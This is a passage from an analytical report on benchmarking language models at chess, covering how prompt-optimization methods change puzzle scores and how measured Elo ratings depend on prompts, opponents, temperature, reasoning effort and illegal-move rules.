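| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 14 | 26.3% | 32.4%* | 33.9%* (SIMBA) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,529 | 31.7% | 23.2% | No method beat the original |
| Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor | 8,227 | 31.9% | 28.9% | 32.7% (SIMBA) |

Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained 7.6 points, or about 42 puzzles, and overtook Luna and Muse Spark, which had started more than five points ahead. Its final lead was only about 12 puzzles over Luna and six over Muse Spark's best result, so the new order could be due to chance. But it clearly caught up with them, and a tester who used only the plain instruction would have rated it well below the other two.

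Four of the eight models showed no significant gain with any method. GEPA raised the average score of six models and beat MIPROv2 on seven, but it added less than one point on Flash Lite, where there was most to gain. Among these models, the choice of model mattered much more than the choice of prompt. Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 55.4% of the puzzles with the plain instruction, far more than any target model, though it cost 54 times as much per move as Flash Lite.

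The significance tests are weaker than the stars make them look. Lesort and colleagues compared changed prompts with the original 43 times without correcting for the number of comparisons. About two would pass by chance, but 14 passed, so the missing correction can't explain most of the stars. A bigger problem is that the tests measure variation between runs on the same 559 puzzles. The models ran at temperature 0 and their results varied little between runs, so even a small gain could count as significant.

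Whether a gain would hold on new puzzles depends on how many results changed in each direction. If the new prompt solves $b$ puzzles that the old one missed, and misses $c$ that the old one solved, then chance alone rarely takes

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

above 2. DeepSeek V4 Pro's best average was 10 puzzles above its starting score. If it gained 20 and lost 10, $z$ is 1.8, which is not quite enough. Flash Lite's gain is safer, because even 92 puzzles gained and 50 lost would give 3.5. Lesort and colleagues report only the totals, so the smaller gains remain uncertain.

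For the three strongest models that improved significantly, most of the gain came on puzzles rated below 2200, especially short ones and those that end in checkmate. On longer puzzles, the models chose more correct moves but rarely solved the whole puzzle, partly because every move must be correct. A model that finds each move independently 50% of the time solves 3% of five-move puzzles, and one that does so 60% of the time still solves only 8%. Puzzles of three or more moves made up 43% of the test, so the headline score understates the improvement.

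The gains don't convert neatly into Elo either. On the one- and two-move puzzles, a 200-point rise in puzzle rating multiplied the models' odds of success by 0.72. Under the Elo formula, it would multiply them by 0.32.

### Why examples helped Flash Lite and hurt Luna

BootstrapFewShot changes only the examples in the prompt, yet it improved Flash Lite four-fifths as much as SIMBA did. Examples therefore seem to help this model more than new instructions do.

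The examples may have shown Flash Lite how to format its answer. With the original prompt, it gave an illegal or unreadable answer in 4.9% of positions, even though the prompt listed the legal moves. If those answers had been as accurate as the rest, its puzzle score would have risen by only about one to three points, so the examples probably also changed which legal moves it chose.

Luna scored 8.5 points lower with BootstrapFewShot. Random search, which could reject examples, returned the original prompt in all three runs. The effect of examples had already varied between models in earlier trials. Three hand-written examples greatly improved GPT-4o, while GPT-4o Mini gained nothing here. However, GPT-4o's examples also showed it how to continue a move list, whereas the JSON instructions in the puzzle prompts already specified the answer format.

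Luna and Muse Spark were the only targets that wrote much before answering, and both did worse with BootstrapFewShot. The examples show a position followed immediately by a move, which may lead a reasoning model to think less. This would not affect a model that already answers at once. *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, suggests the same explanation for a drop in performance on maths and science questions when the prompt included three examples with answers but no reasoning.

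Reduced reasoning may not be the only cause, because examples with full reasoning can hurt too. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested small models on school maths problems. Mathstral, a model tuned for mathematics, solved 83.8% without examples and at most 74.2% with example solutions written by people. With example solutions it had written itself under the same plain prompt, it solved up to 83.6%. Pushkin and colleagues think that having to copy someone else's style distracts the model. Comparing the length of Luna's answers with and without examples would help separate the two explanations, but Lesort and colleagues give output lengths only for the original prompt.

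Asking for an answer without reasoning also limited what the search could find. Five of the models typically answered in 12 to 15 tokens, too few to write out the board or compare moves. A prompt that told them to do either would have conflicted with the fixed instructions around it. The small gains are therefore weak evidence of what these models could do if they were allowed to reason before answering.

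These results are also weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026, for which the study did not optimize prompts. In *Compile as Hypothesis*, Yang and Li (2026) found no significant gains from prompt search for the reasoning model qwen3.8-flash on tasks outside chess, though some of their test sets had only 20 problems. They argue that a better prompt can fix formatting errors but can't supply missing knowledge. With GPT-6, GEPA did raise the score on a financial task, partly because it inferred the grading rules from the feedback.

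### What the winning prompts contained

Flash Lite's winning prompts were short. They averaged 930 characters, 78% of them in examples and the rest in chess guidance. One of the three was just the original instruction followed by three solved puzzles. The last puzzle gives Black 25 legal moves to choose from and the answer "Re3+" in this position:

```
3k4/p4Rp1/p7/6p1/Q2PP3/6r1/P5q1/3RK3 b - - 5 26
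```

The answer is in SAN, although the legal moves are listed in UCI notation, and it should end in # because the move is checkmate. All three SIMBA runs gained at least six points, so this prompt gained at least that much without any new advice.

The answer in all three of its examples is a check, and in two of them it is checkmate. The examples may have taught Flash Lite to look for checks first, which would fit the large gains on checkmate puzzles. Replacing them with three examples whose answers are quiet moves would test this. If Flash Lite improved just as much, the kind of move in the examples would not matter.

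The winning GEPA prompts averaged between 2,109 and 3,626 characters, depending on the model, and combined chess advice with formatting rules and a role for the model to play. In a small trial by the blogger kosti, described in *Trying out the GEPA prompt optimizer with chess puzzles*, GEPA produced a long, detailed set of rules for GPT-4.1 mini on how to read a FEN, check that lines are clear and confirm that a supposed checkmate leaves no escape. The score barely changed, but with five puzzles for training and five for validation, the trial could have detected only a very large gain. Still, kosti doubts that instructions alone can fix a model's reading of the board, which seems reasonable because the model has to read the board correctly to follow them.

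### Moving a prompt to another model

Lesort and colleagues also took the best prompt found for each model except Luna, for which the original prompt had scored best, and tried it on the seven other models. Of these 49 combinations, 31 improved the score, 16 lowered it and two left it unchanged.

Seven of the improvements come from Jev's prompt, which helped every other model by 0.2 to 3.1 points. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro to 17.6%, above the 16.3% it reached with GEPA's own search. Without Jev's prompt, the count is 24 better and 16 worse, which is not far from what chance might give. The combinations also share prompts and models, so they are not independent tests.

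Flash Lite's prompt had the largest gain on its own model but hurt five of the seven others. This may have been because its examples suited Flash Lite in particular. Such differences make it harder to compare models fairly. Testing every model with a prompt tuned on one of them may favour that model, while running a separate search for each rewards models that improve more with prompt search.

Lesort and colleagues chose the prompts by their scores on the test puzzles, then used the same puzzles to measure how well the prompts transferred to other models. This could slightly inflate the prompts' scores, especially on the models they were chosen for. Results outside chess are mixed as well. On coding tasks, *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) found an average gain of 3.5 points with a model's own prompt and 1.3 points with another model's.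 In a language test in *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), prompts from other models lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average.

### From puzzles to games

Three of the models that had improved on puzzles then played short games against Stockfish with the old and new prompts. Each game started from one of ten positions, either the normal start or a common opening, and ended after at most ten moves by the model. Three runs gave 30 games per prompt. Lesort and colleagues used Stockfish to measure the regret of each legal move, in centipawns.

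| Old → new prompt | Mean regret | Median regret | Illegal attempts | Games lost by checkmate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 56 → 53 | 8 → 8 | 5 of 278 → 10 of 267 | 0 → 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4,608 → 4,517 | 47 → 33 | 5 of 247 → 3 of 271 | 9 → 6 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 7,094 → 7,030 | 71 → 48 | 0 of 275 → 2 of 287 | 14 → 9 |

None of the reductions in mean regret was statistically significant. For DeepSeek and Qwen, the mean is also a poor measure of ordinary moves. A forced checkmate seems to count as about 100,000 centipawns, so about 11 moves that missed or allowed one would account for DeepSeek's entire mean with the old prompt. A single such move adds about 400 centipawns to the mean, more than four times the measured improvement.

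The medians and the checkmates are more encouraging. DeepSeek and Qwen together lost 23 of 60 games by checkmate with the old prompts and 15 of 60 with the new ones. That difference could be due to chance, and the medians come from different positions because each prompt led to different games. Flash Lite's play hardly changed, even though it had gained by far the most on puzzles.

A puzzle has a tactic to find, but most opening positions don't, so examples that encourage a model to look for checks would be of little use in them. The games were also too short to produce an Elo rating or test endgames.

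Searching for a prompt on whole games may work better. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026), GEPA clearly raised the Elo of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, at tic-tac-toe. But the model's play became much more repetitive. Against one fixed opponent, the number of different games in 200 fell from 96 to six. A model whose chess prompt was tuned against a single engine could likewise end up repeating a few lines that beat that engine, so its rating would need checking against other opponents.

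## How far a measured rating moves with the test set-up

Most public chess tests give each model a single Elo number. That number depends on the model, but also on the prompt, the sampling settings, the rule for illegal moves and the opponents. Published results allow a rough estimate of how much each part of the set-up matters.

### From a score to a rating

By the Elo formula, a score of $p$ against one opponent corresponds to a lead of $400\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$ points.

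In the ablations by Kolasani and colleagues, o4-mini scored 73.3% against a random mover with the default prompt, or 22 points from 30 games. It scored 96.7%, or 29 points, when the prompt always included the board and the legal moves. The two leads are

$$400\log_{10}\frac{22}{8} \approx 175 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 400\log_{10}\frac{29}{1} \approx 585,$$

so the change of prompt seems to be worth about 410 Elo points.

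Not all of this is a gain in chess skill. In the larger sample of default games, nearly all the points that o4-mini dropped were in draws. Of these draws, 21 came from the 100-move limit, 13 were stalemates and 7 ended with too few pieces left for checkmate. If o4-mini had won those 21 games, its lead in that sample would have been about 300 rating points instead of 155. The move limit, which the testers chose, could therefore account for up to 150 rating points.

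Near 100%, a small change in score also changes the converted rating a lot. With the better prompt, one more draw in place of a win would have reduced the lead from 585 to 512, and one fewer draw would have raised it to 708. With the default prompt, the same half point changes the lead by only about 15. Allowing for the draws, the 95% margin on the 410-point gap is roughly ±250. A score of 100% or 0% has no finite rating, so the LLM Chess leaderboard, which continues this benchmark, leaves the Elo column empty for models that win or lose every game.

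The leaderboard now combines games against the random mover with games against the Dragon engine. For o4-mini with the default prompt, the two sets of games give fairly similar ratings. The random mover rates about −122 on the engine's scale, and o4-mini's results against it imply a rating of about 53. Its 30.3% score in 33 games against Dragon's lowest level, rated 250, implies about 105. If the better prompt added 410 points, o4-mini should score about 77% against that level. Kolasani and colleagues ran their ablations only against the random mover, so this prediction is untested.

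### The choice of opponents

The benchmark's best-known rating is 758, for o3 at low reasoning effort. Kolasani and colleagues published o3's score against each engine level, so readers can calculate a separate rating from each score. The ratings below include the 35 points the team adds because the models always played Black.

| Dragon level (assumed rating) | o3, low: score | Rating implied | Grok 3 Mini, high: score | Rating implied |
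|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (250) | 81.8% | 546 | 51.5% | 296 |
| 2 (375) | 72.7% | 580 | 48.5% | 400 |
| 3 (500) | 75.8% | 733 | 41.2% | 473 |
| 4 (625) | 68.2% | 792 | 38.2% | 577 |
| 5 (750) | 71.9% | 948 | 25.0% | 594 |
| 10 (1375) | 3.0% | 808 | – | – |

If the engine's assumed ratings were right, each column of implied ratings would stay about the same across levels. Instead, o3's implied rating rises by 400 points between level 1 and level 5, about twice what chance could explain with some 33 games per level. The formula that Kolasani and colleagues use gives a margin of only about ±65 on the overall rating of 758, because it leaves out any error in the engine's ratings.

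Timeouts might explain some of this. Kolasani and colleagues counted them as losses in the engine games, so a model that times out in a fixed share of its games can never score near 100%, however weak the engine. But only OpenAI's models timed out often, and Grok shows the same pattern without frequent timeouts. It seems more likely that the gaps in strength between Dragon's lowest levels are much smaller than the assumed 125 points. Whatever the cause, a model tested only against level 1, as o4-mini was at low effort, probably gets a lower rating than it would against level 5.

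### Temperature and reasoning effort

Temperature also affects the measured rating. In *Debunking the Chessboard*, Acher counted every illegal move as a lost game and found that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct rated 1742 at temperature 0 and 1519 at 0.8. The model played only about 101 games at the higher setting, but the 223-point gap is well outside the margin of error, which is roughly 100 points if the opponents were similar.

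More of the games at temperature 0.8 contained an illegal move (29%, compared with 12%), but that explains little of the gap, because the ratings from legal games alone are 1789 and 1573. The model must also have chosen worse moves. At temperature $T$, a model picks a move $m$ with probability proportional to $P(m)^{1/T}$, if each move is treated as one token. If it gives the best move a probability of 60% and four others 10% each, it always plays the best move at temperature 0 but only 70% of the time at 0.8.

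Many reasoning models don't let testers set a temperature, but they often have a setting for how much they reason. Its effect can be enormous, as the ratings in chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* show. This site had rated more than 130 combinations of model and setting by November 2026:

| Model | None or minimal | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
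| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 328 | 649 | 1866 | 1755 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 457 | 307 | 735 | 1585 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 1225 | 1507 | 1587 | 1495 |
| GPT-5.5 | 103 | 523 | 464 | 378 | 501 |

These ratings have 95% margins of about 110 to 250 points, which are too wide for many of the smaller differences to be meaningful. But Gemini 3 Flash gained about 1,500 points between minimal and medium reasoning effort, far more than any change of prompt has produced. GPT-5.5 gained about 400 points from a little reasoning, with no measurable gain beyond that. A reasoning model's rating is therefore hard to interpret without the effort setting.

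### Illegal moves and retries

The rating also depends on how the tester scores games with an illegal move. Acher rated gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct at 1743 when leaving out the 70 such games, and at 1696 when counting them as losses. The choice also changed which colour the model seemed to play better. Its rating was 1809 as Black and 1725 as White with those games left out, but 1671 as Black and 1715 as White when they counted as losses.

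Leaving these games out favours the model. Acher used Stockfish to check 48 of the games that ended with "1-0", and in 44 of them the model faced a forced checkmate or was more than five pawns behind.

The cost of counting such games as losses depends on the opponent. If a model forfeits a share $f$ of its games and scores $p$ in the rest, its rating falls by

$$400\log_{10}\frac{1-(1-f)\,p}{(1-f)(1-p)}.$$

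How much a rating falls when illegal moves count as losses depends on the opponent. GPT-4 made an illegal move in just under a third of its games against Stockfish and a similar share against a random mover. It lost nearly every game against Stockfish even without this rule, so its rating fell only from 1371 to 1305. Against the random mover, it scored 58.5 points in the 59 games without an illegal move, a lead of about 827 Elo points. Counting the other 26 games as losses reduces that lead to about 138.

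The number of retries allowed can matter just as much. A model whose first try is legal 95% of the time, and which corrects half of its illegal moves at each retry, would forfeit 87% of 40-move games with no retries, 64% with one and 22% with three. If it scored 75% in the games it didn't forfeit, its rating would be 389 points below its opponents' with no retries, 171 below with one and 59 above with three.

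Some harnesses also repair a model's moves. Acher automatically completed GPT-4's unfinished pawn promotions but not gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's. This slightly favoured GPT-4 in the comparison. Acher calls such repairs a grey area because the test may then be measuring a corrected GPT.

### The same models on different public tests

Public harnesses differ on nearly all of these points. This report's main source for the settings of Kaggle's 2025 text-only chess contest is tontuftechies' blog post *Meet Kaggle's Game Arena* (2025). Chess Arena (not the *ChessArena* study) is an open server where anyone can connect a model.

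| Test | What the model sees | Legal moves | After an illegal move | Rating scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM CHESS | Unicode board on request, no past moves | On request | Up to three attempts per exchange, then a loss | Dragon levels, tied to chess.com |
| Kaggle text chess | FEN and past moves in PGN | Not given | Up to three more tries | Matches between models, with an estimated human rating |
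| chessbenchllm | FEN, ASCII board, past moves, the model's earlier reasoning | Not mentioned | One retry, and a second illegal move forfeits | Fixed engines, tied to Lichess Classical |
| Chess Arena | FEN, ASCII board, list of pieces | Given | Counted per 100 moves | Its own scale, fixed by Stockfish levels and a random mover |

Three of these tests have rated o3. Its rating is 758 at low effort in LLM CHESS and 1334 (95% interval 1079 to 1589) in chessbenchllm. For the Kaggle contest, Chessdom reports an estimated human rating of 1686.

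The difference between the first two ratings may come mostly from their scales. LLM CHESS measured its random mover at −122, while chessbenchllm assigns its own a rating of 400, the lowest possible on Lichess. o3 is therefore about 880 points above the random mover in LLM CHESS and 934 above it in chessbenchllm. These gaps could be similar by coincidence, since chessbenchllm did not measure the 400 and o3's effort setting may have differed.

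A change of scale can't explain how differently two sites rate Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026), a blog post from July 2026, cites ratings from the site ChessBench. *ChessBench* (2026), a longer summary of those ratings written by the chatbot Claude, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1149 and GPT-5.5 at 1119. On chessbenchllm, a separate project, Gemini 3.1 Pro rates 2037 at medium effort and 2178 at high, while GPT-5.5 rates between 378 and 523 with reasoning. The gap between the two models is therefore 30 points on ChessBench and at least 1,500 on chessbenchllm.

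Illegal moves may account for part of the difference between GPT-5.5's two ratings. ChessBench's coherence score is a model's share of legal moves multiplied by its share of games without an illegal move. GPT-5.5 scores 0.89, so at least 89% of its games had no illegal moves. On chessbenchllm, only 97–98% of its first tries were legal, so at least half of its 40-move games would contain an illegal try. Gemini's legality looks about the same on both sites, so its gap of roughly 900 points must have another cause, such as the effort setting or the opponents. Neither jonathan's post nor the summary gives the prompt, the effort settings or the retry rule.

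Two testers gave gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct similar ratings, 1643 on chessbenchllm and 1696 in Acher's games, though again the scales differ. It is still the best model without reasoning on chessbenchllm, about 1,000 points ahead of GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off.

The newest models have ratings on chessbenchllm too. These ratings all come from the harness in the table above, unless the harness has changed since the site described it in early 2026.

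| Model (effort) | Rating | 95% interval | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (medium) | 2025 | 1902–2148 | 36 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (high) | 1783 | 1410–2156 | 4 |

The site estimates that these ratings would be lower on FIDE's scale, at about 2132 for Gemini 4 Carbon, 1763 for GPT-6 Astra and 1652 for Claude Fable 5.2. Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over GPT-6 Astra is barely statistically significant, and GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Fable 5.2 is not significant.

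Google's Gemini models lead on both ChessBench and chessbenchllm, despite their different harnesses. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash also topped the Kaggle leaderboard in early 2026. So the order of the best models may depend less on the set-up than their ratings do.

### Which prompt should count

*A Harness for LLM Chess*, a blog post on Lichess, argues that language models are terrible at chess "mostly because we're prompting them badly". It compares the usual test to blindfold chess, since the model has to reconstruct the board from a conversation. On this view, a rating should come from the best prompt anyone has found. A model can't consistently play good moves by accident, so a strong result under one prompt shows ability even if the model plays badly under another.

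The author built a harness that always shows the board, rejects illegal moves and lets each model see its own earlier reasoning. The models still gave away rooks and described positions that were not on the board, so bad prompting can't have been the whole problem. Bad prompting also can't explain why ratings on chessbenchllm range from −500 to above 2200, since the site describes only one prompt format.

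The opposing view is that a model that needs a special prompt doesn't have the skill in the ordinary sense. Someone who knows chess can play from a board or a diagram without a list of legal moves. Kolasani and colleagues similarly interpret the large differences between their settings as a lack of robustness in the models' reasoning.

*ChessBench* concludes that the models lack an adequate internal picture of the board, mainly because giving Claude Opus a list of legal moves raised its legal-move rate from 8% to 73%. The 8% is hard to reconcile with chessbenchllm, where every Claude Opus model made at least 85% of its moves legally on the first try. ChessBench's figure may count whole games, since a model that makes 94% of its moves legally would get through 40 moves without an error about 8% of the time. If it doesn't, the low rate probably reflects ChessBench's prompt or how it reads answers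 more than the model's picture of the board.

*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* offers better evidence for this view. The study tested several models with the same FEN prompt on 500 well-known positions, 500 reached by random moves and 500 with pieces placed at random. Illegal moves became much more common as the positions became less familiar, although the rules stayed the same. A badly worded prompt can't easily explain the increase, because the same wording worked better in familiar positions.

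The study also found that models with little or no reasoning did no better than random play in the strangest positions. That comparison is less clear because the study scored each illegal move as a loss of 1,000 centipawns, while the random player made only legal moves. A model that made illegal moves 30% of the time would lose an average of 300 centipawns per position from those moves alone.

The best prompt is the fairer basis for a claim about what a model can do, but testers need to limit how much help the harness gives the model with the chess, such as listing the legal moves. They also need to test the winning prompt again in a fresh set of games. If a tester tries ten equally good prompts in 100 games each and reports the highest rating, chance alone will inflate that rating by about 55 points on average.

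A rating measured with the best prompt is a poor guide to how well a chatbot plays when someone simply asks it for a move, so testers should also report the rating with a plain prompt. The gap between the two ratings would show how much the model's skill depends on the prompt.

### What a report must state

To be comparable with others, a rating needs to come with:

- the exact model version and provider, and any quantization (compression of the model's weights)
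- the reasoning effort, token limit and temperature
- the full prompt for one move, including the position format, past moves and any list of legal moves
- how the harness reads and repairs moves, how many retries it allows and what the model sees after an error
- how illegal moves, timeouts and games that reach a move limit count
- the opponents, their versions, settings and assumed ratings, and the score against each one
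- the number of games, the colours and the starting positions
- the rating formula, the scale and the margin of error
- how many prompts the tester tried before choosing this one

Some testers already disclose part of their test set-up. Chess Arena requires every entry to name its model, provider and harness, and gives each combination of settings its own rating. Epoch AI publishes the prompt and token budget for its chess puzzles.

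One harness can run very different tests, so its name alone doesn't identify the test set-up. The *Game Arena* code can present the position as a FEN, a drawing or an image, with or without the past moves and the legal moves. It can prompt the model again after an illegal move, or send the same prompt several times at once and play the most common answer. If a move is ambiguous, the code picks one of the possible meanings at random.
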